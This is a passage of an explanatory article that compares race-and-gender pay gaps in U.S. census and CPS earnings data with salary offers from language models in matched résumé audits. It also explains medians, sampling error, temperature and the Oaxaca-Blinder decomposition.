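# Pay gaps by race and gender in U.S. earnings data and in salary offers generated by AI

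## What the earnings figures and the model experiments measure

U.S. government surveys show large pay gaps, or differences in earnings, between groups defined by race and gender together. The eight groups compared here are Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. More recently, researchers have asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to name a salary for a described job candidate. They then vary the candidate's name or another sign of identity to see whether the salary changes. A 2024 experiment compared such salary offers with census earnings.

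A survey records what people in many different jobs earned, while a model returns a figure for one described candidate. The raw gap in a survey is the difference between two groups' median earnings. It reflects everything that separates the groups at work, including their occupations, hours, years of experience, where they live, and how employers treat them. When a model's offer drops after a change of name, none of those things has changed. The survey gap is therefore a poor target for a model, because a model that reproduced all of it between identical candidates would offer some of them less for differences they do not have.

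A comparison can still show whether the groups rank in the same order in both sets of figures, and how far apart they are in each. A shared order would be some evidence that a model had learned the pattern of actual pay from its training text, though the order could match for other reasons.

### The two surveys

The census earnings come from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the U.S. Census Bureau runs year-round. Each month, the Bureau sends a questionnaire covering more than 40 topics to a random sample of addresses, then combines the answers, according to its *Understanding the 2024 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2025). The Bureau's *Sample Size Definitions* puts the current sample at about 3.54 million addresses a year. The number of interviews is lower because some addresses are shops or do not exist, and some households refuse to answer, although the law requires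 them to.

This survey defines earnings fairly broadly. The questionnaire wording in IPUMS USA's *Total personal earned income*, part of a public archive of census data, asks for wages, salary, commissions, bonuses and tips from all jobs, before taxes. A second question asks for net income from self-employment. Both cover the past 12 months. A salary offer is narrower, normally the base pay for one job that the candidate has not started.

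The 12 months covered also depend on when a person answers the survey. In the 2016 survey, a person answering in January reported income from January through December 2015, and a person answering in December reported income from December 2015 through November 2016 (Census Bureau, 2017). A "one-year" estimate thus draws on pay from 23 months. The Bureau adjusts for inflation, so the 2022 table gives earnings in 2022 dollars.

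One-year estimates exist for the nation and for areas with at least 65,000 people. The newest, for 2025, were delayed. In August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) had no release date because it was still working out how to comply with a new Commerce Department order on protecting respondents' identities in published statistics. It later scheduled the release for October 29 (Census Bureau, 2026).

Many familiar pay-gap figures come instead from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The CPS yields two earnings series. One comes from an annual supplement, collected from February to April. Its interviewers ask about more than 50 sources of income, in far more detail than the ACS, according to the Census Bureau's *Differences Between the American Community Survey (ACS) and the Annual Social and Economic Supplement*. The other series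 covers usual weekly pay, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds it from a quarter of the households in the monthly survey. The weekly series leaves out all self-employed people, even those who have incorporated their business, according to a technical note from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | American Community Survey | CPS annual supplement | CPS weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 3.54 million addresses a year | About 100,000 addresses over three months | A quarter of about 60,000 households a month |
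| Period of pay | The 12 months before the answer | The previous calendar year | A usual week, averaged over the year |
| Self-employment income | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Usual full-time group | 35 hours or more, for at least 50 weeks | 35 hours or more, for at least 50 weeks | 35 hours or more, with no minimum number of weeks |

Ratios from different columns can differ without either being wrong. The ACS has a larger sample, which matters most for the smaller groups. All of these figures carry sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from surveying only some households. The Census Bureau publishes a 90 percent margin of error beside each ACS estimate, meaning that one can be 90 percent confident that the true value is within that margin of the estimate.

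In the weekly series, estimates for smaller groups are less precise. For 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put median weekly earnings at $1,288 for White men who worked full time, with a standard error of $6, and at $1,726 for Asian men, with a standard error of $31. The 90 percent margins of error, about 1.645 times the standard errors, are roughly $10 for White men and $51 for Asian men. White men outnumber Asian men in full-time wage and salary work by more than ten to one, so the sample includes far more of them. The $438 difference between the medians is far larger than either margin, but a $40 gap between two small groups could be due to sampling error.

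### Medians, full-time work and the race questions

Both agencies usually report the median. Half the workers in a group earn more than this amount and half earn less. A few very high earners can pull the mean, or ordinary average, well above the median. If five workers earn $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $305,000, their median is $50,000 but their mean is $100,000, even though four of them earn $60,000 or less. Experiments with language models often report mean offers. Extreme values distort these means less than they would in a survey, because a model seldom returns an extreme figure for an ordinary job, but a mean of offers and a median of earnings are still different statistics. Percentages of a reference group's pay are easier to compare than dollar amounts. The reference group, whose pay counts as 100 percent, is usually White men.

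The main census table covers full-time, year-round workers aged 16 and over. The Census Bureau's definition for the CPS supplement requires at least 35 hours of work a week for at least 50 weeks of the year. This restriction removes one source of the pay gap between men and women, since 21 percent of women and 11 percent of men worked fewer than 35 hours a week in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But 21 percent of full-time men and 12 percent of full-time women usually worked 41 hours or more, so differences in hours still explain some of the pay gap between them.

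Race needs more care than gender because federal surveys have long asked about race and Hispanic origin in two separate questions. In the weekly earnings series, the White, Black and Asian groups all include Hispanic people, who are also counted in the Hispanic group. This overlap pulls the White median toward the Hispanic median, so the gap between them looks somewhat smaller than it would if the White group excluded Hispanic people. In the model experiments, researchers assign each invented candidate to only one group, so a candidate with a Hispanic name is counted only as Hispanic.

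The two-question format may not last. A 2024 revision of the federal standard calls for one combined question, and the Census Bureau's *SPD 15 Implementation Plan* proposed adopting it in the ACS from 2027, leaving the 2025 survey on the old format. In September 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* that under one proposal the census would stop asking about race altogether. If the question changes, anyone comparing earnings from before and after will have to separate changes in pay from changes in how people are classified.

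### How a language model produces a salary

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text the model continues or answers. It might describe a nurse with eight years' experience and ask for a starting salary in dollars. The model computes a score for every possible next piece of text (a word, part of a word, or a few digits), turns the scores into probabilities, picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a salary the same way it produces any other phrase. Unless the developers have connected the model to a pay database or a search engine, it can't look up wages, so the figure depends on patterns from training and on every detail of the prompt, including the candidate's name.

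Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of continuation. If a continuation has score *s* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). Suppose only two answers are possible, $90,000 and $85,000, and the first scores one point higher. The model picks $90,000 about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88 percent at 0.5, and about 62 percent at 2. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the answer with the highest score.

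This matters for experiments on pay because models tend to favor round numbers. Suppose a model offers either $90,000 or $85,000, and changing the candidate's name lowers the probability of $90,000 from 73 to 60 percent. At temperature zero the offer stays at $90,000, while at temperature 1 the average offer over many runs falls by about $650. If a different name lowered the probability below 50 percent, the offer at temperature zero would drop by $5,000. Neither setting is the correct one, and a gap measured at one may not appear at the other. Even at a low temperature, identical requests can return different outputs in practice, so a careful experiment repeats some prompts unchanged to measure how much the offers vary when the candidate is the same.

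### Matched audits and their human ancestor

These experiments usually use a matched audit. The researcher writes one candidate profile, makes copies that differ only in a signal of identity, and compares the model's answers. Since the qualifications are the same in every copy, they cannot explain a consistent difference between the answers.

For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 occupational categories and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now rather old, estimated a salary for every version. In one pair, the same HR administrator appears as Mrs. Emily Walker and as Mr. Ryan Allen. Across all the résumés, GPT-4o-mini in the role of a recruiter estimated salaries $899 higher on average for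 the male versions.

The $899 difference can't be attributed to the name alone, because the versions also differed in pronouns and descriptive wording. Mrs. Walker was described as an "understanding" professional and Mr. Allen as a "technical" one. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions identical descriptions on 300 résumés, the male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior HR expert. A matched audit measures the response to everything the researcher changed, so how well it isolates the effect of gender or race depends on how much else differs between the versions.

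The same difficulty affects the White group in particular. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidate's group in 504 versions, each with a name and a line about affiliations. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5 percent of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but in 8 percent for White candidates, for whom they mostly answered that they could not tell. In this experiment, at least, comparing a group with "White" candidates is close to comparing it with candidates whose race the models did not identify. A survey does not have this problem, because a member of the household reports everyone's race.

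Economists and sociologists developed the method to study human employers, long before it was applied to language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had White- or Black-sounding names. The résumés with White-sounding names received about 50 percent more callbacks. In 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues reported a much larger experiment of the same kind, with more than 83,000 applications. They found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, a result Keita and colleagues cite as background to their own work.

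These experiments measured only callbacks. The applicants were invented and could not attend interviews, so no employer made an offer. An employer who passes over some Black applicants might pay those it hires the same as everyone else, or less, and the callback rate doesn't show which. The human experiments therefore provide no dollar gap to compare with a model's. That is one reason to use census earnings, which are in dollars, although the workers they cover are not matched as the invented applicants were.

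### Race and gender together

Both the survey tables and the audits can split people by race, by gender, or by both at once. The last approach is called "intersectional", a term from legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). One case she discussed was a suit by Black women against General Motors. The court refused to let them combine race and sex in a single claim, and it saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, though those women were White. Crenshaw argued that a group defined by both race and gender may fare differently from what either alone suggests, and that looking at one at a time can hide the difference.

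In 2024, Black men's median weekly earnings were $1,002, or 78 percent of White men's $1,288. White women's median was $1,061, or 82 percent. Multiplying those two percentages would put Black women's median at 64 percent of White men's, or about $825. Their actual median was $922, or 72 percent, which was higher than that estimate but lower than the medians for Black men and White women.

Crenshaw's point holds if the separate race and gender gaps are an unreliable guide to the gap for a group defined by both, even if that group does no worse than the sum of the two gaps. An audit of a model's salary offers could miss such a pattern if it averaged men and women within each race, or the races within each gender.

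## Median earnings by race and gender in the American Community Survey

Among people who worked full time, year-round in the United States in 2022, median earnings were $83,743 for Asian men and $40,664 for Hispanic women, a little under half as much. Both figures come from table S2002 of the ACS, which lists median earnings by sex and race. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) compares eight medians from this table with the salary offers of two language models.

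| Group | Median earnings, 2022 | Percent of White men's median | Women's median as a percentage of men's in the same racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | $83,743 | 121.9 | |
| White men | $68,677 | 100.0 | |
| Asian women | $66,693 | 97.1 | 79.6 |
| White women | $54,453 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Black men | $50,001 | 72.8 | |
| Hispanic men | $47,103 | 68.6 | |
| Black women | $44,131 | 64.3 | 88.3 |
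| Hispanic women | $40,664 | 59.2 | 86.3 |

Men had higher median earnings than women in every racial group. Among both men and women, Asian people had the highest median, followed by White, Black, and Hispanic people. Asian and White women also had higher medians than Black and Hispanic men.

The gaps between adjacent groups are very uneven. Asian men's median was $15,066 higher than White men's, which was only $1,984 higher than Asian women's. White women's median was $12,240 below Asian women's, and each group after that was between about $2,900 and $4,500 behind the one above. The difference between the highest and lowest medians equals 63 percent of White men's median. At these rates, a Hispanic woman earning her group's median would need about 20 months to earn what a White man at his group's median earned in 12.

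White men are the usual reference group even though they are not the highest paid. The American Association of University Women justifies this choice in *The Not So Simple Truth About the Gender Pay Gap* (2026) by describing White, non-Hispanic men as the group facing the fewest structural barriers in the labor market. Another reason is that surveys can estimate White men's median earnings precisely, because they made up about 42 percent of full-time wage and salary workers in 2024, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics counts. A different reference group would change the percentages but not the order. For example, Hispanic women's median earnings are 59 percent of White men's and 49 percent of Asian men's.

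The 2021 ACS figures were almost the same as those for 2022. *Women in the Workforce* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used 2021 ACS data on full-time workers. For every dollar White men earned, Hispanic women earned an estimated 58 cents, Black women 63 cents and White women 79 cents. Asian women earned 97 cents, according to WIA Report's *General Accounting Office Examines Educational Disparities in the Gender Pay Gap*. The 2022 medians work out to 59, 64, 79 and 97 cents, in the same order. GAO wrote that its report "neither confirms nor refutes the presence of discriminatory practices," and the same is true of the 2022 table because it contains only raw gaps.

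### Newer figures

The Census Bureau released its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on October 29, 2026. *Map shows household income for every state* (Marsden, 2026) gives the new median household incomes as $122,161 for Asian households, $90,931 for non-Hispanic White households, $76,206 for Hispanic households and $59,022 for Black households. All four were higher than in 2024.

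Household income is a poor substitute for individual earnings. Hispanic households have $17,184 more income than Black households, yet in the 2022 table Black men earned more than Hispanic men, and Black women more than Hispanic women. Household income combines the pay of everyone in the home with pensions, benefits and other income, and the figures include households where nobody works full time. A group with more earners per household can therefore rank higher in household income even if its individual workers earn less.

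The CPS annual supplement has individual medians for all eight groups in 2023 and 2024. *Gender Wage Gap Worsens for Second Year in a Row* (2025), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), reports these medians in 2024 dollars and counts only non-Hispanic people as White. The newest weekly series with all eight groups is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The next table shows each group's median as a percentage of White men's.

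| Group | ACS, 2022 | CPS annual, 2023 | CPS annual, 2024 | CPS weekly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 122 | 120 | 123 | 131 |
| White men | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Asian women | 97 | 94 | 96 | 103 |
| White women | 79 | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| Black men | 73 | 73 | 69 | 77 |
| Hispanic men | 69 | 66 | 65 | 74 |
| Black women | 64 | 66 | 65 | 70 |
| Hispanic women | 59 | 58 | 58 | 66 |

The clearest change in the annual series was in 2024, when White men's earnings lead over White women and Black men grew. After adjusting for inflation, White men's median earnings rose from $77,910 to $80,000, while White women's fell from $62,010 to $61,500 and Black men's fell from $57,010 to $54,900. Asian women's median rose from $73,370 to $76,760.

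Most of these changes are weak evidence of a real shift, because sampling error alone can move a group's median by a few percent between two years. According to the Census Bureau's *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025), median earnings for full-time, year-round workers, men and women combined, rose significantly only for Hispanic workers (4.9 percent) and the broader White group, which includes Hispanic people (2.7 percent). Earnings did not change significantly for Black, Asian or non-Hispanic White workers.

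For men and women overall the samples are much larger and the trend is easier to see. Women's median for full-time, year-round work was 84.0 percent of men's in 2022, the highest in IWPR's series, which goes back to 1960. It fell to 82.7 percent in 2023 and 80.9 percent in 2024. That year men's median rose 3.7 percent while women's did not change significantly, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*. In 2025 the ratio recovered to 84 percent, as the Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women* reports. The weekly data point the same way: in the third quarter of 2026, median pay was $1,135 for women and $1,359 for men, again 84 percent, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?*

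The gender gap was unusually narrow in 2022, at least in the CPS, and it has since widened and narrowed again. AAUW thinks the gap was narrow partly because many lower-paid women stopped working during the pandemic. A median covers only people with earnings, so it rises when low earners drop out, even if nobody's pay goes up. The gap widened as these women returned. IWPR also points to the return of lower-paid service jobs held mainly by women, and suggests that a strong labor market helps men more because well-paid overtime is more common in their jobs and they have less trouble bargaining for big raises. Neither organization measures how much each factor contributed.

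AAUW's own ratios show how the trend differed by race. All are percentages of the median for White, non-Hispanic men.

| Women | Full-time, year-round, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 99 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 80 | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 66 | 65 | 67 | 59 |
| Black | 69 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| Hispanic | 57 | 58 | 58 | 54 |
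| Native American | 59 | 58 | 58 | 53 |

Black women's earnings fell relative to White men's in both years, while Hispanic women's barely changed. The choice of survey affects these comparisons at least as much as the year. For 2022, AAUW reports that Black women earned 69 percent of White men's median using the CPS, but the figure is 64 percent using ACS medians. That five-point difference is larger than the decline AAUW reports over the next two years.

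The last column adds part-time and part-year workers. With them included, Asian American women's median earnings drop from 96 percent to 85 percent of White men's, the largest drop of any group in the table. The near-equality between these two groups holds only for people who work full time all year.

### How firm the order is

Eight sets of figures cover all eight groups: the ACS table for 2022, the CPS annual medians for full-time workers and for all workers in 2023 and 2024, and the weekly medians for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Most come from the same survey, so they are not independent, but they differ in how they define earnings and full-time work and in who counts as White.

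Asian men rank first and Hispanic women last in all eight sets. Between them, only three pairs of adjacent groups change order. White men are ahead of Asian women in the ACS and in the annual CPS figures but behind them in the weekly ones. White women are ahead of Black men except among all workers in 2023, when Black men's median was $49,810 and White women's was $47,480. Hispanic men are ahead of Black women except among full-time workers in 2023, when Black women led by $370. A year later Hispanic men led by $80, effectively a tie.

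No group ever moves more than one place from its rank in the 2022 table. The groups fall into five stable tiers, from highest to lowest median earnings: (1) Asian men, (2) White men and Asian women, (3) White women and Black men, (4) Hispanic men and Black women, and (5) Hispanic women. If a model's salary offers reverse two groups within a tier, that is weak evidence that the offers depart from actual pay. Offers that rank Asian men below White men would be stronger evidence, because Asian men earn more in all of the survey data.

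In the 2025 weekly data, Asian women's median was $1,395, which is $41 more than the $1,354 median for White men, the reference group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates these medians by sorting reported pay into $50 intervals and estimating where the middle worker falls within an interval. The two medians are in neighboring intervals. If the standard error for Asian women is close to the $31 reported for Asian men in 2024, the 90 percent margin of error for the difference is about $52, so the $41 difference could be due to sampling error. The 2025 figures also average only 11 months because the government shutdown prevented the October survey.

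However, Asian women also led by $74 in 2023 and by $77 in 2024. A lead three years in a row is less likely to be due to chance, and differences between the surveys probably explain some of the reversal. The weekly series excludes the self-employed. In the 2021 ACS data, women who worked for their own incorporated business earned 69 cents for every dollar earned by men who did the same, compared with 82 cents among full-time workers overall, according to GAO. Excluding a group with such a wide gender gap tends to raise women's pay relative to men's. The weekly series also counts only usual earnings from a person's main job, so it may miss a large annual bonus.

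Another possible reason is that the weekly series includes Hispanic men in the White group, which lowers the White median. The annual CPS figures exclude Hispanic people from the White group, and in those figures White men are ahead of Asian women. But White men are also slightly ahead in the ACS table, where the White group probably includes Hispanic people, so the definition of "White" can't be the whole explanation.

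### Predicting women's pay from the separate gaps

Suppose someone knows the gender gap among White workers and the race gaps among men, but has no figures for Black, Hispanic or Asian women. If gender had the same proportional effect in every racial group, the missing medians would follow from a simple formula:

predicted pay of women in a group = pay of men in that group × (White women's pay ÷ White men's pay)

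Multiplying Black men's median earnings of $50,001 by 0.793, the ratio of White women's earnings to White men's, predicts about $39,600 for Black women. Multiplying White women's median of $54,453 by 0.728, the ratio of Black men's earnings to White men's, gives the same prediction. Black women's actual median was $44,131, roughly 11 percent higher.

Another way to combine the gaps is to subtract dollar amounts. White women earned $14,224 less than White men, and subtracting that amount from Black men's median leaves $35,777.

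| | Actual median | Predicted with the ratio | Actual minus predicted | Predicted by subtracting $14,224 | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | $44,131 | $39,645 | +$4,486 | $35,777 | +$8,354 |
| Hispanic women | $40,664 | $37,347 | +$3,317 | $32,879 | +$7,785 |
| Asian women | $66,693 | $66,399 | +$294 | $69,519 | −$2,826 |

Black and Hispanic women earned more than either method predicts. Asian women earned almost exactly what the ratio predicts but $2,826 less than the subtraction predicts. In these data, being both Asian and a woman therefore comes with an extra disadvantage only if gaps are measured in dollars rather than percentages.

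Percentages are usually a better choice than dollars. Subtracting $14,224 lowers Asian men's median earnings by 17 percent and Hispanic men's by 30 percent, so using the same dollar amount for every group means assuming that the gender gap is proportionally larger for low-paid groups. Dollar amounts matter for other questions, such as whether a worker can pay the rent.

Economists usually analyze the logarithm of pay, where multiplying two ratios becomes adding their logarithms. The term "additive" penalties in a study therefore often refers to the ratio method described here, which can cause confusion when comparing results.

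In the CPS annual figures for 2024, the median was 22 percent above the ratio prediction for Black women and 17 percent above it for Hispanic women. In the weekly data for 2025, the differences were 11 and 8 percent, close to those in the 2022 ACS. Black and Hispanic women's medians were therefore above the prediction in all three datasets, though the size of the difference varied by about a factor of two. Asian women's median showed no consistent difference, at 2 percent above the prediction in the annual data and 4 percent below it in the weekly data.

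An analyst who estimated pay from only the separate race and gender gaps would underestimate Black women's pay by thousands of dollars but would be about right for Asian women. Only an intersectional comparison shows which groups such estimates fit.

### A smaller gender gap and lower pay

Black women earned 88 percent of what Black men earned in 2022, while White women earned 79 percent of what White men earned. It may seem odd that the group with the smaller gender gap is the worse paid. The explanation is that the two percentages have different bases. A group's ratio to White men is the product of two other ratios:

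women's pay ÷ White men's pay = (pay of men in the group ÷ White men's pay) × (women's pay ÷ pay of men in the group)

Black women's median earnings are 0.643 of White men's. This is the ratio of Black men's earnings to White men's (0.728) multiplied by the ratio of Black women's earnings to Black men's (0.883). For Hispanic women, the same calculation is 0.686 × 0.863, or 0.592. White women's ratio is 0.793, which reflects only the gender gap among White workers. Black and Hispanic women are much further behind White men than behind men of their own group because, as IWPR also notes, Black and Latino men earn far less than White men.

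White women had higher median earnings than Black and Hispanic men, so Black and Hispanic women would still have earned less than White women if the gender gap within each group had closed. Black men's median was $50,001, which was $4,452 less than White women's. White women's median was 109 percent of Black men's and 116 percent of Hispanic men's.

There is no single way to divide the $24,546 gap in median earnings between Black women and White men into a part due to race and a part due to gender, because the gender gap differs between racial groups. One calculation adds the race gap among men ($18,676) to the gender gap among Black workers ($5,870), so race seems to account for about three quarters of the total. Another adds the gender gap among White workers ($14,224) to the race gap among women ($10,322), which puts the share for race at 42 percent. Both calculations are correct, so whether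 race or gender accounts for "most" of the gap depends on which one is used.

The gender gap within a racial group can narrow without women being better off. In the CPS annual data, Black women's median earnings rose from 90.8 percent of Black men's in 2023 to 94.1 percent in 2024 because Black men's median fell. Black women's own median hardly changed, going from $51,780 to $51,660. Over the same year, it fell from 66.5 to 64.6 percent of White men's median.

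Medians can't explain why the gap between men and women is narrower among Black and Hispanic workers. Black women may have more schooling than Black men on average, which would narrow the raw gap between them even if employers paid Black women less than equally qualified Black men. Among Hispanic workers, the gap looks narrower partly because figures for full-time, year-round workers leave out many lower-earning women. When IWPR includes part-time and part-year workers in the 2024 figures, Hispanic women's pay falls from 89.6 to 80.2 percent of Hispanic men's. For White women, the drop is about four points. The gap within a group could also be narrow if its men, like its women, are concentrated in low-paid jobs.

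### Double jeopardy

Sociologists have debated these patterns under the name "double jeopardy", the idea that women from racial minorities carry the full disadvantage of both their race and their gender. Using data from the 2000 census, Emily Greenman and Yu Xie found in *Double Jeopardy?* (2008) that the gender gap in earnings was generally smaller among minority workers than among White workers, so minority women earned more than they would have if they had carried both penalties in full. The 2022 medians show the same pattern for Black and Hispanic women, but not clearly for Asian women, whose gender gap was about the same as White women's.

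The gender penalty compares women with men of the same group, so it can be small when both are underpaid. A small penalty therefore doesn't mean that minority women are well paid or that they face no discrimination as women. Black women's median earnings in 2022 were $4,486 higher than predicted but still the second lowest of the eight groups.

*Returns in the Labor Market*, a 2022 article by Mark Paul, Khaing Zaw and William Darity, instead examines the part of the wage gap that remains after accounting for workers' measured characteristics. It concludes that the penalties for belonging to more than one disadvantaged group can't be separated and added up. This adjusted gap can differ from the raw one. For instance, Black women could earn more than the raw gaps predict because of their education, yet still face a large unexplained penalty compared with White men who have the same education.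 The two studies agree that a formula built from separate race and gender effects is unreliable, and they measured different enough things that neither refutes the other.

Matched audits of language models hold qualifications constant, so their results are more comparable to adjusted pay gaps than to the medians in table S2002. If a model offered Black women lower salaries than both Black men and White women, the result would resemble double jeopardy in its original sense, regardless of the raw medians.

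### Whom the groups include and leave out

The White group in the 2022 table probably includes some Hispanic people. The Census Bureau's list of the table's variables labels the row "One race--White", which excludes people who reported more than one race but not Hispanic people who reported only White. Nghiem and colleagues call their group simply "White", which suggests they used this row. If so, some workers count toward both the White and the Hispanic medians.

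Removing Hispanic workers from the White groups would very likely raise the White medians and lower every other group's pay as a percentage of White men's. It would be unlikely to change the order of the groups, because White men's median would have to rise by more than $15,000 to pass Asian men's, and White women's by more than $12,000 to pass Asian women's. The effect on percentages matters more when comparing these figures with those from IWPR and AAUW, which both use non-Hispanic White men as their reference group.

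"Asian" is an even broader label. It covers people with origins in India, China, the Philippines, Vietnam, Myanmar and many other countries, whose families arrived at different times and with very different amounts of education. Their earnings vary widely, so the median of $83,743 for Asian men is a poor guide to earnings in any one of these communities. The label may also cover a different mix of people in the survey than in an experiment, because many of the Asian first names that Nghiem and colleagues used, such as Nghia, Quynh and Thao, are Vietnamese.

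The pay gap also varies with the type of job and the kind of average used. Among full-time managers in 2021, Asian women earned 86 cents on average for every dollar White men earned, according to a later GAO report, compared with 97 cents at the median for full-time workers generally. The 86-cent figure compares means, so a few very highly paid managers may account for some of the difference.

National medians also reflect geography. In AAUW's state figures, which come from the ACS, women in Maryland had median earnings of $70,808, while men in Mississippi had $53,553. Groups are not spread evenly across the states, so part of any national gap reflects where people live and what employers there pay. If a prompt about a job gives no location, the model's answer has to assume one.

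Several groups, including Native American women, are not among the eight. Native American women earned 58 percent of White, non-Hispanic men's median in 2024, according to AAUW, and the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Native American Women and the Wage Gap* gives a similar figure of 57 cents on the dollar. Hispanic women, the lowest-paid of the eight groups, earned about the same share, so they are not clearly the lowest-paid group in the country. AAUW took the Native American and Pacific Islander figures from the ACS and the others from the CPS, so a difference of one or two percentage points between the two sets of figures means little.

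Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women earned 67 percent of what White men earned. Among managers, their average pay was 49 cents for every dollar White men earned in 2021, according to the GAO report. Statistics that combine them with Asian women hide this gap. IWPR notes that Pacific Islanders tend to earn much less than Asian workers. Yet in 2023 the combined group of women earned 92.9 percent of White men's median, close to the 94.2 percent for Asian women alone, because Asian women far outnumber Pacific Islander women.

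The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial workers out of its weekly earnings release because its sample contains too few of them. The ACS is large enough to have separate rows for all three. Nghiem and colleagues limited their experiment to four racial and ethnic groups because of limited resources and data, and they suggest that future research include Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial workers.

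## How much of the gap remains within the same occupation

A salary offer is for one candidate and one job, so the best benchmark for gaps in AI-generated offers is the pay gap between similar people in the same job. That gap is usually smaller than the raw gap, but how much smaller depends on how similarity is defined.

### A two-job example

Suppose an economy has only two jobs. One pays $100,000 and the other $40,000, and everyone in a job gets the same pay.

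| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the $100,000 job | 60% | 30% |
| Share in the $40,000 job | 40% | 70% |
| Average pay | $76,000 | $58,000 |
| Median pay | $100,000 | $40,000 |

Group B earns 24 percent less than group A on average and 60 percent less at the median, but people in the same job earn the same amount. The whole gap comes from occupational sorting, the uneven distribution of groups across higher-paid and lower-paid occupations.

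The median exaggerates the gap here because the middle worker in group A has the better job and the middle worker in group B has the worse one. If group B's share in the better job rose from 49 to 51 percent, its median would jump by $60,000 but its average by only $1,200. Actual pay varies much more smoothly, so real medians seldom jump like this.

A model that had learned this economy's pay perfectly would offer $100,000 to any candidate for the better-paid job. The survey medians would show a 60 percent gap and the model's offers would show none, even though the model and the employers set pay in the same way.

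The US Department of Labor (2024) estimated that, compared with White men, Black women lost $42.7 billion in wages in 2023 and Hispanic women lost $53.3 billion. It attributed these losses "entirely" to the concentration of both groups in lower-paid jobs. The word "entirely" probably reflects how the Department defined the losses, since other data also show sizable pay gaps within occupations.

### Explained and unexplained parts

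Economists often separate the effect of sorting from unequal pay with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. The analyst first runs a regression for each group to estimate its "returns", meaning how much each characteristic, such as a year of experience or a particular occupation, adds to pay. The gap in average pay then splits into two parts:

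average pay of A − average pay of B = (*X*ᴬ − *X*ᴮ) × *β*ᴬ + *X*ᴮ × (*β*ᴬ − *β*ᴮ)

*X* is a group's average characteristics, *β* is its returns, and the raised letters label the groups. The explained part, (*X*ᴬ − *X*ᴮ) × *β*ᴬ, is the pay difference that comes from having different characteristics. The unexplained part, *X*ᴮ × (*β*ᴬ − *β*ᴮ), comes from getting different pay for the same characteristics. With several characteristics, each part is the sum of one such product per characteristic. The unexplained part also includes any flat pay difference unrelated to the characteristics.

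Suppose the better job now pays group B $95,000. Holding it adds $60,000 to pay in group A and $55,000 in group B. Group B's average falls to $56,500, so the gap is $19,500. The explained part is 0.30 × $60,000, or $18,000, and the unexplained part is 0.30 × $5,000, or $1,500.

The split depends on which group's returns the analyst uses to value the difference in jobs. With group B's returns instead, the explained part is $16,500 and the unexplained part is $3,000. The total is the same but the unexplained part has doubled, and the analyst can't determine from the data which returns to use.

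### Estimates for men and women

*The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017) applied the method to 1980–2010 data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Unlike the ACS, the survey records how many years people have actually worked. The paper compares the logarithm of hourly pay for full-time wage and salary workers aged 25 to 64.

| | 1980 | 2010 |
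|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 37.9% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted for education, experience, region and race | 28.9% | 17.9% |
| Also adjusted for occupation, industry and union coverage | 20.6% | 8.4% |

In 2010, differences in occupation accounted for about 33 percent of the raw gap, industry for 18 percent and experience for 14 percent. Women had slightly more education than men, so the gap would have been a little wider if their schooling had been equal. About 38 percent of the gap remained unexplained.

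Blau and Kahn also found that the gap narrowed much more slowly among high earners and by 2010 was noticeably larger for them than for other workers. A single adjusted figure for the whole workforce may therefore understate the gap in the best-paid professions.

GAO's *Gender Pay Differences* (2020) examined records for about 2.1 million federal employees. Women earned 93 cents for every dollar men earned in 2017, up from 81 cents in 1999. Measured factors such as occupation explained only 1 cent of the 7-cent gap.

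About 86 percent of the gender pay gap in federal jobs was unexplained, more than twice the share in Blau and Kahn's data, but the unexplained gap was smaller, at 6 cents on the dollar. The overall gap had narrowed partly because men and women in federal jobs had become more alike in occupation and other measured factors. As those differences shrink, they explain less of the gap, so the unexplained part can make up most of a small gap.

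The 6-cent figure is an average. GAO found that the unexplained gap with White men was larger for Hispanic, Black and Native American women than for White women or for Asian and Pacific Islander women.

### Race and gender together

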